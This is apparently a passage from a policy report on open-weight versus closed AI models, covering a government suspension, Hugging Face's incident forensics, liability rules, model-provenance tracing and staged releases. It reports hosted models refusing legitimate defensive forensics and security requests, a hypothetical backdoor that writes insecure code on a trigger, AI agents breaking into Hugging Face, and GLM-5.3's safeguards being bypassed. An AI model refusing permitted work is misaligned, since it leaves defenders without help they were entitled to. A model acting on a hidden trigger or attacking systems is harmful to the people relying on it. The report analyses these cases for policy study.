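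More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the restrictions. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders also argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

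The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Customers also got back a slightly different product, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often.

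A company running an open-weight model on its own servers would have lost nothing on 12 June. But an independent copy protects its holder from justified orders as well as mistaken ones. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user within hours, which would have mattered if the government had been right that the model was giving attackers dangerous new help. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process could reduce mistaken orders while keeping the power to stop a dangerous model.

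### Hugging Face's forensic work

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. AI agents reconstructed the sequence of events, identified the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

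Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said they were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with refusals reduced for a test of hacking ability. It confirmed that Hugging Face had started the forensic work with open models before the two companies made contact. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only afterwards. Hugging Face later named Claude Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

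Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). His company's business depends on open models, so he has a reason to promote them, but OpenAI's account supports his version of events. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials referenced in it, on Hugging Face's own systems. In its disclosure, the company draws a more modest lesson than Delangue does. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident, and says the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

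Refusals had hindered defenders before. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests that student teams made to language models while defending live networks in an American competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that did not, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

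These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The researchers also counted vague answers as refusals and tested only one open-weight model, which is not enough to show that open-weight models generally refuse less. But the underlying problem remains. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests, to be more certain of catching the harmful ones.

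Closed providers can reduce this problem by checking who their customers are. Anthropic now runs a verification programme whose Defense Access tier covers incident response and malware analysis, and independent researchers can apply. If Hugging Face had been approved before the attack, it might have been able to use a hosted model, but it would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company's servers. Approved users can also lose access without warning. The security partners that Anthropic had trusted with Mythos 5 lost access to it in June, along with everyone else.

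Few organisations could copy what Hugging Face did. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to the trade publication Forkast. Even a compressed version that stores each weight in half a byte needs about 370 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that hardware limits most local users to small models, which are usually less capable than the best closed ones. A company without suitable machines can rent them or pay a host, but it depends on a supplier again. It still has more choice than a closed model's customer, because several hosts can offer the same open-weight model.

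### Whether more defenders would fix flaws sooner

Delangue also argues more broadly that attackers already use AI agents not bound by guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. Defenders could then find and fix more flaws before attackers exploit them. But publishing the weights also gives the model to attackers, so the argument depends on whether defenders or attackers would otherwise wait longer for a model that capable.

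Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this question mathematically. When a developer withholds its weights, sophisticated attackers can try to steal them, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival's model. Defenders look for substitutes too. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Because immediate release gives everyone access, it raises the group's probability of having the ability by the same amount.

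His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers have few ways to get a substitute, so their rate is close to zero. The rates produce these results after one year:

| Group | Has a substitute if the developer withholds the weights | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
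| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Close to 100 percentage points |

In this example, release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Commey therefore considers release worthwhile only if it helps defenders prevent more harm than both groups of attackers cause, including the lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall. His rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. When he varied the assumptions in a fuller version of the model, each of the four release policies he compared was best in some cases.

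The assumption that defenders wait longer is also doubtful. A bank can usually buy access to a closed model the day it comes out, so withholding the weights barely delays it. A criminal has to hide his identity or get around the safeguards. The argument for release is stronger for defenders who can't get access to closed models, such as volunteers who maintain free software and cannot afford the fees, or the foreign companies that lost access in June.

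*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace a provider's fees with spending on computers, engineers and checking. A cheap model that reports many false flaws can use up staff time worth more than the fees it saves. According to the paper, open-weight models will probably be most useful in the near term for parts of the job, such as sorting possible flaws, drafting repairs and examining private code that a company cannot send outside.

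Closed models can help defenders find flaws too. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI told the maker of Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software packages, about several flaws its models had found in the program. The Hugging Face case shows that an open-weight model can help investigate an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that wide release speeds up repairs across thousands of organisations. Researchers could test that by comparing how quickly similar organisations, with and without their own models, repair the same newly published flaws.

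### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open-weight models often point to the success of open-source software. According to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the US cybersecurity agency considers open-source software part of the foundation of critical infrastructure. Brookings argues that open AI systems can be a basis for more secure systems because anyone can examine them.

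With ordinary software, a programmer who finds a flaw can often trace it to particular lines of code, rewrite them, and send the change with an explanation to the people who maintain the program. They can read the change and test it before accepting it. Flaws in public code can still go unnoticed for years, but once somebody finds one, many people can understand and check the repair.

Harmful behaviour in a model may depend on millions of weights that also affect useful behaviour, so there is no equivalent of a faulty line of code to correct. The usual repair is to fine-tune the model on better examples, which can change its answers to unrelated questions. Another expert can compare the old and new weights and see that many changed, but she has to test the model again to find out whether the repair worked or introduced a new problem.

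A fix to software or an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. Switching to a corrected model is harder for people who have fine-tuned the old one, because they may have to repeat the fine-tuning and check that their product still behaves as it should.

The comparison with open-source software works better when defenders use an open-weight model to find flaws in other software. A programmer can read the flawed code and judge the suggested repair, even though nobody can read the model that suggested it. Like open-source software, open-weight models also free users from depending on a single supplier. The claim that volunteers will repair the model itself is much less convincing.

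### Shared flaws and planted behaviour

Independent copies of a model share the same faults. If a thousand companies use GLM-5.2 to read their security logs, an attacker can download the model too and experiment until he finds text that misleads it. The same text might then work against many of the companies. This makes the risk that Tse and colleagues describe, of one flaw causing failures in many products, particularly serious for defenders.

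Closed models can also fail for many users at once, as Fable 5 did in June. Using more than one model reduces both dangers. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told the newspaper Dawn that large companies no longer buy from a single AI supplier. Open weights make this easier because a company can keep a spare at little cost until it needs to run the model. The benefit shrinks if everybody chooses the same spare.

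Foreign models may also contain backdoors. A company that runs such a model on its own servers can stop the developer from seeing its data or changing the weights, but the company cannot remove a backdoor it does not know about. A model might, for example, write secure code in ordinary tests but leave a subtle weakness when a prompt mentions a particular government agency.

Brookings says that calls to restrict Chinese open-weight models usually rest on "little to no supporting evidence" of a threat. That is a fair objection to treating every Chinese model as compromised, but backdoors are hard to detect, so the absence of known cases is only weak reassurance. Haitham Mengad, a co-founder of the music company Stems Labs, told Dawn that he saw no risk at all, a stronger claim than anyone can justify.

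The risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. When GLM-5.2 summarised Hugging Face's logs, staff could compare its conclusions with the original records. But an agent with permission to change live systems could do damage before anyone checked its work. Users can cut the model off from the internet, limit its permissions, and compare its answers with those of a model from another developer. These precautions also make sense for closed models, which their developers can alter after a customer has finished testing.

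### Openness and the power of a few companies

Closed developers decide who may use their models, at what price and for which purposes. Brookings warns that if a few of them dominate AI, they may also influence regulation in ways that keep out new competitors. An open-weight alternative weakens their position because customers can leave. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models also make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information and services.

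Many companies make the competition argument too, including Nvidia and Microsoft in a joint letter of July 2026. Some have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models as well as to closed developers. The Atlantic Council commentary quotes the letter, and its author works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West object in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that publishing a model leaves computing power, data and distribution concentrated. A small company can download the weights for free, but it lacks the money and data to train the next frontier model. To reach customers, it may need to rent a large company's data centres and sell through that company's software. It also depends on a rich developer continuing to publish models, and Alibaba's decision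 to withhold its latest flagship Qwen model shows that developers can stop.

Brookings, which favours open weights, acknowledges that venture capital is also concentrated, with far less going to open-weight companies than to OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites Linux and Android as evidence that open systems can support profitable businesses, but calls the comparison imperfect. Android also shows that power can stay concentrated when code is open. Other companies can use its open code, but Google has kept great influence over phones through its app store and services.

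The reply is that a company can compete to provide a model without having trained it. Once the weights are public, hosting companies can compete on price and speed, and other companies can adapt the model for customers the developer ignored. Closed developers also face the threat of losing customers. Andrew Curran, an AI analyst quoted in Dawn, says GLM-5.2 put pressure on their prices just as access to their models began to look unreliable.

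Usage data partly support this reply. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June. DeepSeek now leads by a clear margin. The US order probably explains little of the fall, since it came only on 12 June. The rising price of closed models, which Dawn also mentions, is a more likely cause.

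OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. Its users want to switch between models, and it misses people who use ChatGPT's own app or buy directly from a developer. It also misses copies that companies run privately, so it may undercount open-weight models too. A survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which the Atlantic Council also cites, found that nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Start-ups are more likely than most businesses to try new suppliers, and the figure does not show how heavily they relied on these models.

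Both sources suggest that many developers have a real alternative to the largest American companies, but neither addresses the objection about computing power and data. Most people who call DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter still use somebody else's chips, and DeepSeek's lead could become a new concentration of power. Publishing weights limits a company's power over its customers much more than its power over who can build the next frontier model.

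Governments could also reduce the choice of open models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. Users would keep the older copies they had downloaded, but those copies would become a weaker alternative as closed models improved.

### Control over one's own system and over other people's

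People who say open weights increase control often don't separate users' control over their own systems from the public's control over what others do with theirs. Open weights gave Hugging Face control over its own work, but they also give criminals that freedom.

Spreading power among more users may prevent one company from deciding what everyone can do with AI, but it does not give the public a say in what each user does. That requires laws, and authorities who can find out who is running a model and make them stop. Identifying and stopping users is easier with a central provider, although a government can abuse that provider's control, or the provider can use it to protect its own business.

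An employer that screens job applications with its own copy of an open-weight model can examine the model, adjust it and keep applicants' details away from an outside provider. An applicant the employer unfairly rejects gains none of this control. She may not even know that the employer used AI, and she still needs a way to challenge the decision.

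## Who is responsible for harm after release

To get a remedy, the rejected applicant has to find someone who failed in a duty to her. If the employer used a closed model, the likely candidates are the employer and the company that sold it the service. Many more parties, in several countries, may have handled an open-weight model, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

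### One hiring model and five parties

Suppose a developer publishes a general-purpose language model. A programmer fine-tunes it on several companies' past hiring decisions so that it scores job applications, then uploads the fine-tuned model to a hosting platform. An employer downloads it, and a recruiter there rejects everyone with a low score. The past decisions favoured people with unbroken careers, so the model gives low scores to many women who took time off to have children.

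| Party | What it could have done | Can the applicant identify it? | Who could hold it responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Test the base model for bias and publish its limits | Yes, if the modifier named the base model | A regulator, if the developer broke a duty of its own |
| Modifier | Check the hiring data and compare scores for men and women | Not if it used a pseudonym | A court, if anyone can find the modifier and the court has jurisdiction |
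| Hosting platform | Ask for the model's origin and purpose, and act on complaints | Yes | A court or regulator, mainly if the platform ignored a warning |
| Employer | Test the model before using it and have someone review rejections | Yes | The applicant or a regulator, under discrimination law |
| Recruiter | Read the application instead of relying on the score | Usually through the employer | The employer, which normally answers for its staff |

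The modifier had the best chance to remove the fault, and the employer had the best chance to catch it. The applicant can also identify the employer, and discrimination law in many countries applies to its decisions whether or not it used software. But she first has to learn that a program scored her, and only the employer has the logs, whereas the provider of a closed model might have kept a second set.

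The software company that sells the finished hiring tool could also be sued. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which made the screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Workday supplied a working product, so the ruling is a poor guide to the liability of a company that only published weights.

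Deliberate misuse is different because there may be no employer or software company between the user and the model. For example, a man might use a modified image model on his own laptop to make sexual images of a colleague. He is the most to blame, but he may also be the hardest to find, and the person who adapted the model may have used a pseudonym. The original developer may be the only party that is easy to identify, which helps explain why people argue so much about its liability.

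### Responsibility by control, foresight or use

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Developers would answer for testing and release, hosting platforms for information about a model's origin and the integrity of its files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

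Under this rule, the modifier and the employer would share responsibility for the hiring model. The rule is harder to apply to the original developer, which controls the decision to publish but almost nothing afterwards. Someone still has to decide how much of the later harm to attribute to that decision. Buytaert, who describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights, accepts that publication could be the last point at which anyone can meaningfully control a catastrophically dangerous model. He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

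A stricter rule holds the original developer responsible for harm it could have foreseen, even if someone else modified the model first. California's legislature passed a version of this rule, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would not have applied to lesser harms such as an unfair hiring decision.

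The duty extended to derivative models. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that amount, the original developer's duty would have covered the modified model too. Suppose a group spent $50,000 removing the refusals from a $200 million model, and attackers then used the result to shut down a power grid. The original developer would not have been automatically liable, but the state could have asked whether it had taken reasonable care against that kind of tampering before release.

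The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the requirement to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The final bill therefore did not require developers to recall copies they did not control, although some critics said it did.

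The objection to the duty of care was stronger. Critics said that developers would need confidence that nobody could use their models to cause a catastrophe, which no open developer can have. Supporters replied that reasonable care does not require certainty and that developers already owed it under existing law. They were right about the wording, but determined fine-tuning can undo every known built-in safeguard, so reasonable care for a model with dangerous abilities might have meant not publishing it. For a less capable model, a developer could have cited tests like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss.

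Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. His objection supports holding the deployer, the company that puts a model to use, responsible for the results. Deployers know the setting, and the people they harm can usually find them. This approach works well for the hiring model but does nothing about a criminal who runs his own copy. It can also be hard on a small company that had no realistic way to detect a backdoor in the model it downloaded. Such a company may also be unable to recover its losses from the developer, because standard open-source licences offer the material "as is" and disclaim liability.

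The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, combines parts of these rules. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a finished product liable for its defective components. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it takes on the manufacturer's liability. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can still be liable. The directive covers injuries, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient hurt by a defective medical program could claim under it, but the job applicant could not.

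### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation and a public summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier who passes this threshold has to document only their own changes and added data.

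A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

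A third of that is about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A modifier that continued training all of V3's weights would reach that amount after about 4.9 trillion tokens.

| Invented modification of V3 | Tokens | Share of the original compute | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a company's documents | 100 million | 0.0007% | No |
| Extensive training in another language | 500 billion | 3.4% | No |
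| Retraining on a vast new collection of text | 5 trillion | 34% | Yes |

The guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers that cannot find out or estimate the original figure. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, which a model of V3's design would reach after training on about 150 billion tokens. The company in the middle row would become a provider under this fallback. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

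The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet its test at first. The test measures the scale of a change, which doesn't reliably indicate its danger. The longest fine-tuning attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the models' original training. A person who removes a model's refusals would stay far below the threshold. Under SB 1047, the original developer would still have had a duty of care over such a cheap modification. Under the Commission's test, the original provider keeps its duties for the original model, but nobody becomes the provider of the modified one. Authorities would have to rely on other laws, such as criminal law or the AI Act's separate rules for uses like recruitment.

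### What licences and platforms can enforce

A developer can also set conditions in its licence. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, allows almost any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is more restrictive. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must meet branding requirements.

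Moonshot has a fair chance of enforcing these terms because they apply to large companies that advertise what they sell. If a hosting company offered K3 without an agreement, Moonshot could find it and sue. A ban on harmful uses is much harder to enforce, because the developer usually cannot see the use and a criminal will not worry about breaching a licence. The job applicant could not normally enforce the terms herself, because she is not a party to the licence. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since they are set by a training process rather than written by a person. If it does not, a developer may have to rely on contract law, which is weaker against someone who got the files from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

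Hosting platforms can act faster than courts. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, a version of the open model GPT-J that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an extremist message board. The model was easy to identify because its creator had announced it publicly. Most uploads get far less attention, and Casper and colleagues say platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Removed models can also reappear on other sites. After the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

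In the EU, a hosting service is generally not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the material and fails to act. A woman who finds a model built to produce images of her can therefore give the platform a reason to remove it quickly by reporting it. The hiring model is harder to complain about, because nothing on its download page would show how it treats women.

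### How users traced Rakuten AI 3.0 to DeepSeek

Developers, platforms and courts can apply these rules to a derivative model only if they know what it derives from. On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). The government programme GENIAC had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten said it had drawn on "the best from the open source community" but did not name DeepSeek in that statement or in the model card it published with the weights (Rakuten, 2026).

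Users became suspicious within hours. According to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, which relays a report from the Chinese outlet Guancha, users noticed that the model presented China's claim to the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands alongside Japan's and listed Japanese war crimes. These answers were weak evidence, because a model trained on ordinary history books could also give them.

The configuration file was much better evidence. This short text file comes with the weights and lists what software needs to load them, such as the model type and the size of its layers. Rakuten's file listed the model type as DeepSeek's, as Huxiu's *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026) also reports. That alone could have meant that Rakuten had copied DeepSeek's published design and trained weights from scratch. But World Journal says that Rakuten added a notice with DeepSeek's copyright line after users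 complained that DeepSeek's licence was missing. The file, the notice and the models' identical size (671 billion weights, with 37 billion in use per token) together make it very likely that Rakuten started from DeepSeek V3's weights.

DeepSeek's licence allowed Rakuten to modify V3, sell the result and rename it. Leaving out the notice breached the licence, but this was easy to fix. The more serious problem for oversight was that Rakuten's customers lacked information they needed. A Japanese company testing Rakuten AI 3.0 would want to know about the security weaknesses CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models and check whether Rakuten's version had inherited them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists another GENIAC model, from the company Abeja, that is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosing the base model takes little effort and can be done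 in the name, as with ABEJA-QwQ32b, a model based on Alibaba's QwQ-32B that Rakuten's own announcement compares with Rakuten AI 3.0.

A similar case followed in September, when the Saudi company HUMAIN released a model called M3 and advertised it as "100% Saudi". Readers noticed that it had the same name and size as M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax, with 428 billion weights and 23 billion in use per token. According to Huxiu, Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced the model, then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model.

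### Comparing weights and planting marks

A configuration file is easy to edit, so investigators need stronger evidence when a company denies that its model is related to another. If both sets of weights are public, investigators can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that assumes two models began from separate random weights. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so a tester can shuffle one model's units without changing what it computes. If the models are unrelated, the shuffled copies should resemble the other model about as much as the unshuffled one does.

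The tester makes *m* shuffled copies and counts the number, *k*, that are at least as similar to the other model as the original is. The p-value, which measures how surprising the similarity would be if the models were unrelated, is

p = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*).

If there are 999 copies and none is as similar as the original, the p-value is 1/1000. The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked when someone had fine-tuned one of the models on a lot of text.

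A match shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first. Anyone can run such a comparison, and *iSeal* (2025) warns that people could use a match to claim models they did not make. Release dates will often show which model came first. A developer can also plant a mark during training, such as an odd answer that the model gives only to a secret question, or a faint pattern in the weights that only the developer knows how to find. The mark then links the model to the person who knows the secret.

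These methods are difficult to use across a whole platform. If a tester compared one suspect model with 100,000 unrelated models and flagged every p-value of 1/1000 or less, the tester would get about 100 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce the errors but require more shuffled copies. Casper and colleagues say that mapping the relationships among all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands more models in a day. Current methods also work poorly on models that combine weights from several parents. Casper and colleagues examined reports on ten widely downloaded language models and found no mention of any technique for tracing derivatives, though some developers may use such techniques without saying so.

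### Tracing someone who wants to hide

Tracing is much less reliable against someone who deliberately hides a model's origin. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten recent schemes for identifying models by such marks and evaded all of them while keeping the models useful. Common changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging can also erase marks by accident. *Independence Tests for Language Models* includes another test, based on the models' activations, that is designed to withstand deliberate disguise. It is promising against some kinds of evasion, but failing to find a match would still be weak evidence that a model is original.

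Someone can also copy a model's behaviour without copying its weights by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven ways of detecting derivatives, counts distilled models as unrelated because they inherit no weights. That definition is sensible for the test, but a distilled model may still pick up some of the original's faults. A law that made developers answer only for models containing their weights would not cover distilled models.

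If an attacker runs a modified model on his own server and keeps the weights private, investigators can't compare weights and have at most the model's output. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test for this situation. Language models tend to retain text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier, so a derivative's output may carry a faint trace of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. The test requires the original training data, which most open-weight developers keep secret, and either a lot of output from the suspect model or the computing power to retrain several models.

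Even a certain match would identify only the developer of the base model, who is usually already easy to find. Investigators would still need evidence such as account records, payment records or a seized computer to identify the person who modified the model or used it to cause harm.

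## Ways of releasing a model between closed and open

Tracing modified models is hard partly because an open-weight developer gives the same files to everyone at once and keeps no record of who uses them. A developer can instead limit who gets the model, how much of it they get, or when. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues examined such alternatives in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They argued that for some very capable models the dangers of publishing the weights might outweigh the benefits, at least at first. But a developer may be able to achieve some of the aims of open release, such as outside oversight, faster research and less concentrated control, without publishing the weights.

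### What each kind of release keeps and loses

| Release | Who can inspect the model | Can the developer monitor its use? | Can the developer correct or stop it? | Who can be held responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Approved outsiders, with the tools the developer provides | Yes | Yes | The developer, and users who appear in its logs |
| Gated download | Approved users, as deeply as they like | No, but it knows who received the files | It can only ask recipients to delete them | Known recipients, until the files leak |
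| Staged release | More people at each stage | Until it publishes the weights | Until it publishes the weights | As with a closed model at first, then as with an open one |
| Delayed release | Everyone, once the model is older | Only during the delay | Only during the delay | As with a closed model at first, then as with an open one |
| Publication after outside tests | The testers first, then everyone | Until it publishes the weights | Until it publishes the weights | As with an open model, but with a record of what the developer knew |

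Structured access preserves the developer's controls, but it also lets the developer decide who may inspect the model and for how long.

Gated download works only if every approved user keeps the files private. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. A list of recipients does little to identify a leaker unless each copy has a unique mark.

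Tse and colleagues describe a chip that would run encrypted weights only after an authorised party supplies a key. This could restore some ability to stop copies in use, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model. Another idea is to train selected abilities into separate modules, which the developer could leave out of the public release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

Staged release helps only if the developer can delay or cancel the next stage because of what it learns in the current one. If the developer has already promised a date for the weights, the stages may do little more than briefly delay their release.

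A developer can also keep a model closed while it is among the strongest and release its weights once newer models have overtaken it. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, but by the time researchers get full access, most people may have stopped using the model. Anthropic has kept the weights of its Mythos Preview model private, but its limited release shows what defenders can do with a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. The researchers work for Anthropic, and the number of flaws found does not measure how many computers have since received a fix.

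Outside tests are most useful before publication, when the result can still change the decision. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers may open a model further as the evidence for its safety grows. They want government AI safety institutes to define the danger levels and the test methods.

It is unclear how much a good test result would prove. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

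### The release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.AI combined several of these options. Its new model, GLM-5.3, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training. That training included security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. On ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws that CAISI had used on Kimi K3, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%.

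Z.AI announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and promised to widen access gradually. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that only verified users would have access to the most sensitive hacking functions.

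Accounts of when the service opened differ. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI, say that the partners evaluated the model before broader access opened through the API. SemiAnalysis, citing Z.AI's launch documents, lists the API and the company's coding products as the initial ways to use the model. It also notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published a score by 18 August. If only the partners had access after the announcement, this stage probably lasted a few days at most.

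The weights followed on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That was 11 days after the announcement and three days earlier than expected, although other accounts describe a delay of two weeks.

The findings that Z.AI publicised at launch were about flaws in other people's software, not the safety of its model. It said its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.AI had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the others secret while it notified the projects. This is normal practice and protects users, but it left outsiders able to check only about 2% of the list. The severity of the flaws is also uncertain, since Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high, while My Big Plunge describes 1,097 as medium to high.

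Anyone with suitable hardware can now download GLM-5.3 and check many of Z.AI's scores, because the model card gives detailed test settings. They can also measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. But the card omits the results of the partners' safety evaluation, so readers cannot tell what the partners tried, what they found, or whether any finding would have stopped the release. An outsider would also need the 14 August version to find out whether Z.AI strengthened the model during the delay.

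Tests after publication give some reason to doubt GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the security research firm Irregular also found the safeguards weak. The model refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's simulations and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

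Z.AI had announced several layers of protection, including screening of risky requests and monitoring of the model's work. Of these, only the training to reject malicious tasks comes with the weights. People with their own copy can use the sensitive functions without verification, and Z.AI acknowledged at the launch that it could not control what they did with the model.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

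The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is meant to help developers choose among these kinds of release. It asks them to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, under what rules and with what supervision.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a fault in the model.
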